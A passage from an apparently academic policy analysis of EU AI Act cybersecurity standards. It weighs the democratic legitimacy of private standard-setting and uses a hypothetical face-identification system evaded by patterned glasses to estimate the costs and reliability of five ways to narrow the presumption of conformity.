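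Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, describe a dilemma for the EU, which needs the expertise of private standards bodies but has reason to keep control because the rules are politically important. Drawing on earlier work by Cantero Gamito and others, they argue that delegating rules to these bodies weakens democratic legitimacy. The Commission has followed the AI standards more closely than usual, but once the standards bodies accept its request, it has no formal power over the content until it assesses the result. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) also warns against relying too much on private governance, in both standards and conformity assessment.

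This objection applies even to a technical cybersecurity standard, as the face-identification system shows. A lower match threshold misses fewer wanted people but produces more false matches. The company's hypothetical test claim allowed at most 10 false matches among 10,000 strangers. At that rate, footage of 100,000 passers-by would produce 100 false matches, and the police might stop many of those people. Whether catching more wanted people justifies this is not an engineering question.

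Gornet and Maxwell warn that averages may conceal poor results for one group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 strangers belong to an ethnic minority, and 8 of the 10 false matches involve them. The system still meets the overall limit, but their error rate is 0.8 per cent, about 36 times the rate for everyone else.

Gornet and Maxwell conclude that standards may define measures and methods, but that regulators and judges should decide what level of risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) reach a similar position in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*. Under their approach, standards would specify minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, and people with the legitimacy to make value judgements would then make them locally. The company would have to publish its rates of escapes and false matches, broken down by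 group, but could do so without publishing the patterns that let people escape. Disclosure only to the police force that buys the system would not be enough, because the force does not necessarily represent the people it wrongly stops.

Leaving out every threshold would also be a problem, because assessors would have no common rule for deciding whether a system passes. For some requirements, Kilian and colleagues prefer standards that set performance goals and let companies choose how to reach them. Bisconti and Galisai would keep thresholds out of the general standard and put them into profiles for particular sectors, such as medicine or rail. This would make the thresholds more relevant, but the democratic objection would remain if another private committee wrote the profiles.

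Public bodies could set the thresholds that affect fundamental rights. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw go further in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They argue that the Commission should lead the work on politically contested digital standards and issue them as common specifications. Commission officials said in 2025 that they lacked the time and resources for that, and Hennessy and Mügge caution that heavy intervention could damage the standing of European standardisation more broadly. In the meantime, an authority could take the more modest step of presuming that 6 per cent of wearers escape a match, as the company's test found, without presuming that this rate is acceptable.

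### Five ways to narrow the presumption

Any narrowing of the presumption would shift some work back to providers. Some of the companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, and one medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000. These estimates cover the AI Act as a whole.

The cost of a single test can only be illustrated. Suppose an expert costs €1,000 a day and each volunteer receives €50. The hypothetical test with patterned glasses needed two experts for 20 days and 300 volunteers, so it would cost €55,000 plus laboratory hire.

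#### Citation with restrictions

The Commission could cite the standard but limit the presumption of resilience to attacks the provider has tested the system against. It has already restricted the radio-equipment standards, and CEN and CENELEC would not need to change the text. Of the five measures, this is probably the only one that could apply to the first edition without delaying it, because the others would be easier to write into a later edition.

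A provider of recruitment software would pay mainly for extra documentation, since it would have to justify its protection against untested attacks if an authority asked. A biometrics provider would pay more and launch later, because under Article 43(1) a restriction means an outside assessment of the restricted part. That seems reasonable for a police system, but it might be excessive for a low-traffic system with few likely attackers.

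#### No presumption for justified alternatives

The third principle in CEN-CENELEC's draft allows alternative measures. The Commission could exclude these from the presumption, so that providers could still use them but would have to prove that they work.

The burden would depend largely on suppliers. If a supplier refuses to share its training data, the face-identification company could make its own case that the component complies, find another supplier or train a model from scratch. Small companies would struggle most, because they have little power to make a supplier cooperate. A biometrics provider might also need an outside assessment because it applied only part of the standard.

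If alternatives could keep the presumption of conformity by passing the original technique's test, providers using them would only have to run one more test. This could work for adversarial examples but not for model poisoning, where no test is good enough to show that two safeguards are equally effective. For model poisoning, strictly excluding alternatives from the presumption makes more sense.

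#### A dated list of attacks

The standard could list the attacks that a provider must test for and let the presumption lapse after perhaps 12 months unless the provider repeats the tests using the current list. An annual test with glasses would cost the face-identification company €55,000 a year, more than half of what some interviewees expected to spend on compliance staff.

A list also encourages providers to prepare for the attacks it names, so it should be only a minimum. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, so a separately updated attack list would not automatically have the same legal effect. The standard could avoid this problem by setting a rule, such as requiring tests with relevant methods published at least three months before the test begins. Assessors might then disagree about which methods are relevant, but a non-binding public list could help them.

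#### Compulsory adaptive testing by outsiders

Bisconti and Galisai recommend adversarial testing by teams that are organisationally independent of the developers, but such a team could still work for the same company. Testers from outside the company would provide stronger evidence, since designers often miss attacks on their own defences.

The face-identification company would pay at least €55,000 for the test, and the outsiders would need time to learn how the system works. To test the model against a well-informed attacker, they would also need a full copy of it, which would give thieves another place to steal it from. The expense could keep a start-up with fewer than 20 employees out of the market.

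A standard may not be the right place to make outside testing compulsory, because standards bodies normally write requirements so that a manufacturer, a customer or an independent body can check them. The Commission could instead use a delegated act to extend the notified-body procedure to systems that providers now assess themselves. It could limit the cost by starting with systems that people have a strong motive to attack, such as those for policing and border control. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, however, predicted in 2021 that once standards existed, assessors designated under the AI Act might never be needed, even for biometrics.

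#### Retesting when new attacks appear

Many providers could not afford a full test after every new publication, and Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that repeated full evaluation can be prohibitively expensive. They want standards to distinguish between what providers can monitor continuously, what they should test periodically and which changes require a formal reassessment. The provider would set the rule for re-evaluation in advance, so that it could not dismiss an unfavourable result after seeing it.

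The face-identification company could begin with a small trial. When somebody publishes a relevant attack, an expert spends five days reproducing it, and 30 volunteers walk past the camera in the new glasses. If the system fails to match more than five of them, the company runs the full test. At the same rates as before, the small trial costs €6,500, so four in a year would cost €26,000. Providers covered by the Cyber Resilience Act would pay part of this cost anyway.

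With such a rule, fewer than one trial in 100 would miss an attack that lets 40 per cent of wearers escape. An attack no better than the old one, with an escape rate of 6 per cent, would trigger an unnecessary full test about as rarely. The trial is much less reliable for moderate changes. About seven times in ten, it would miss a rise to 15 per cent, which is above the company's own limit of 10 per cent. The company would therefore still need a full test at regular intervals.
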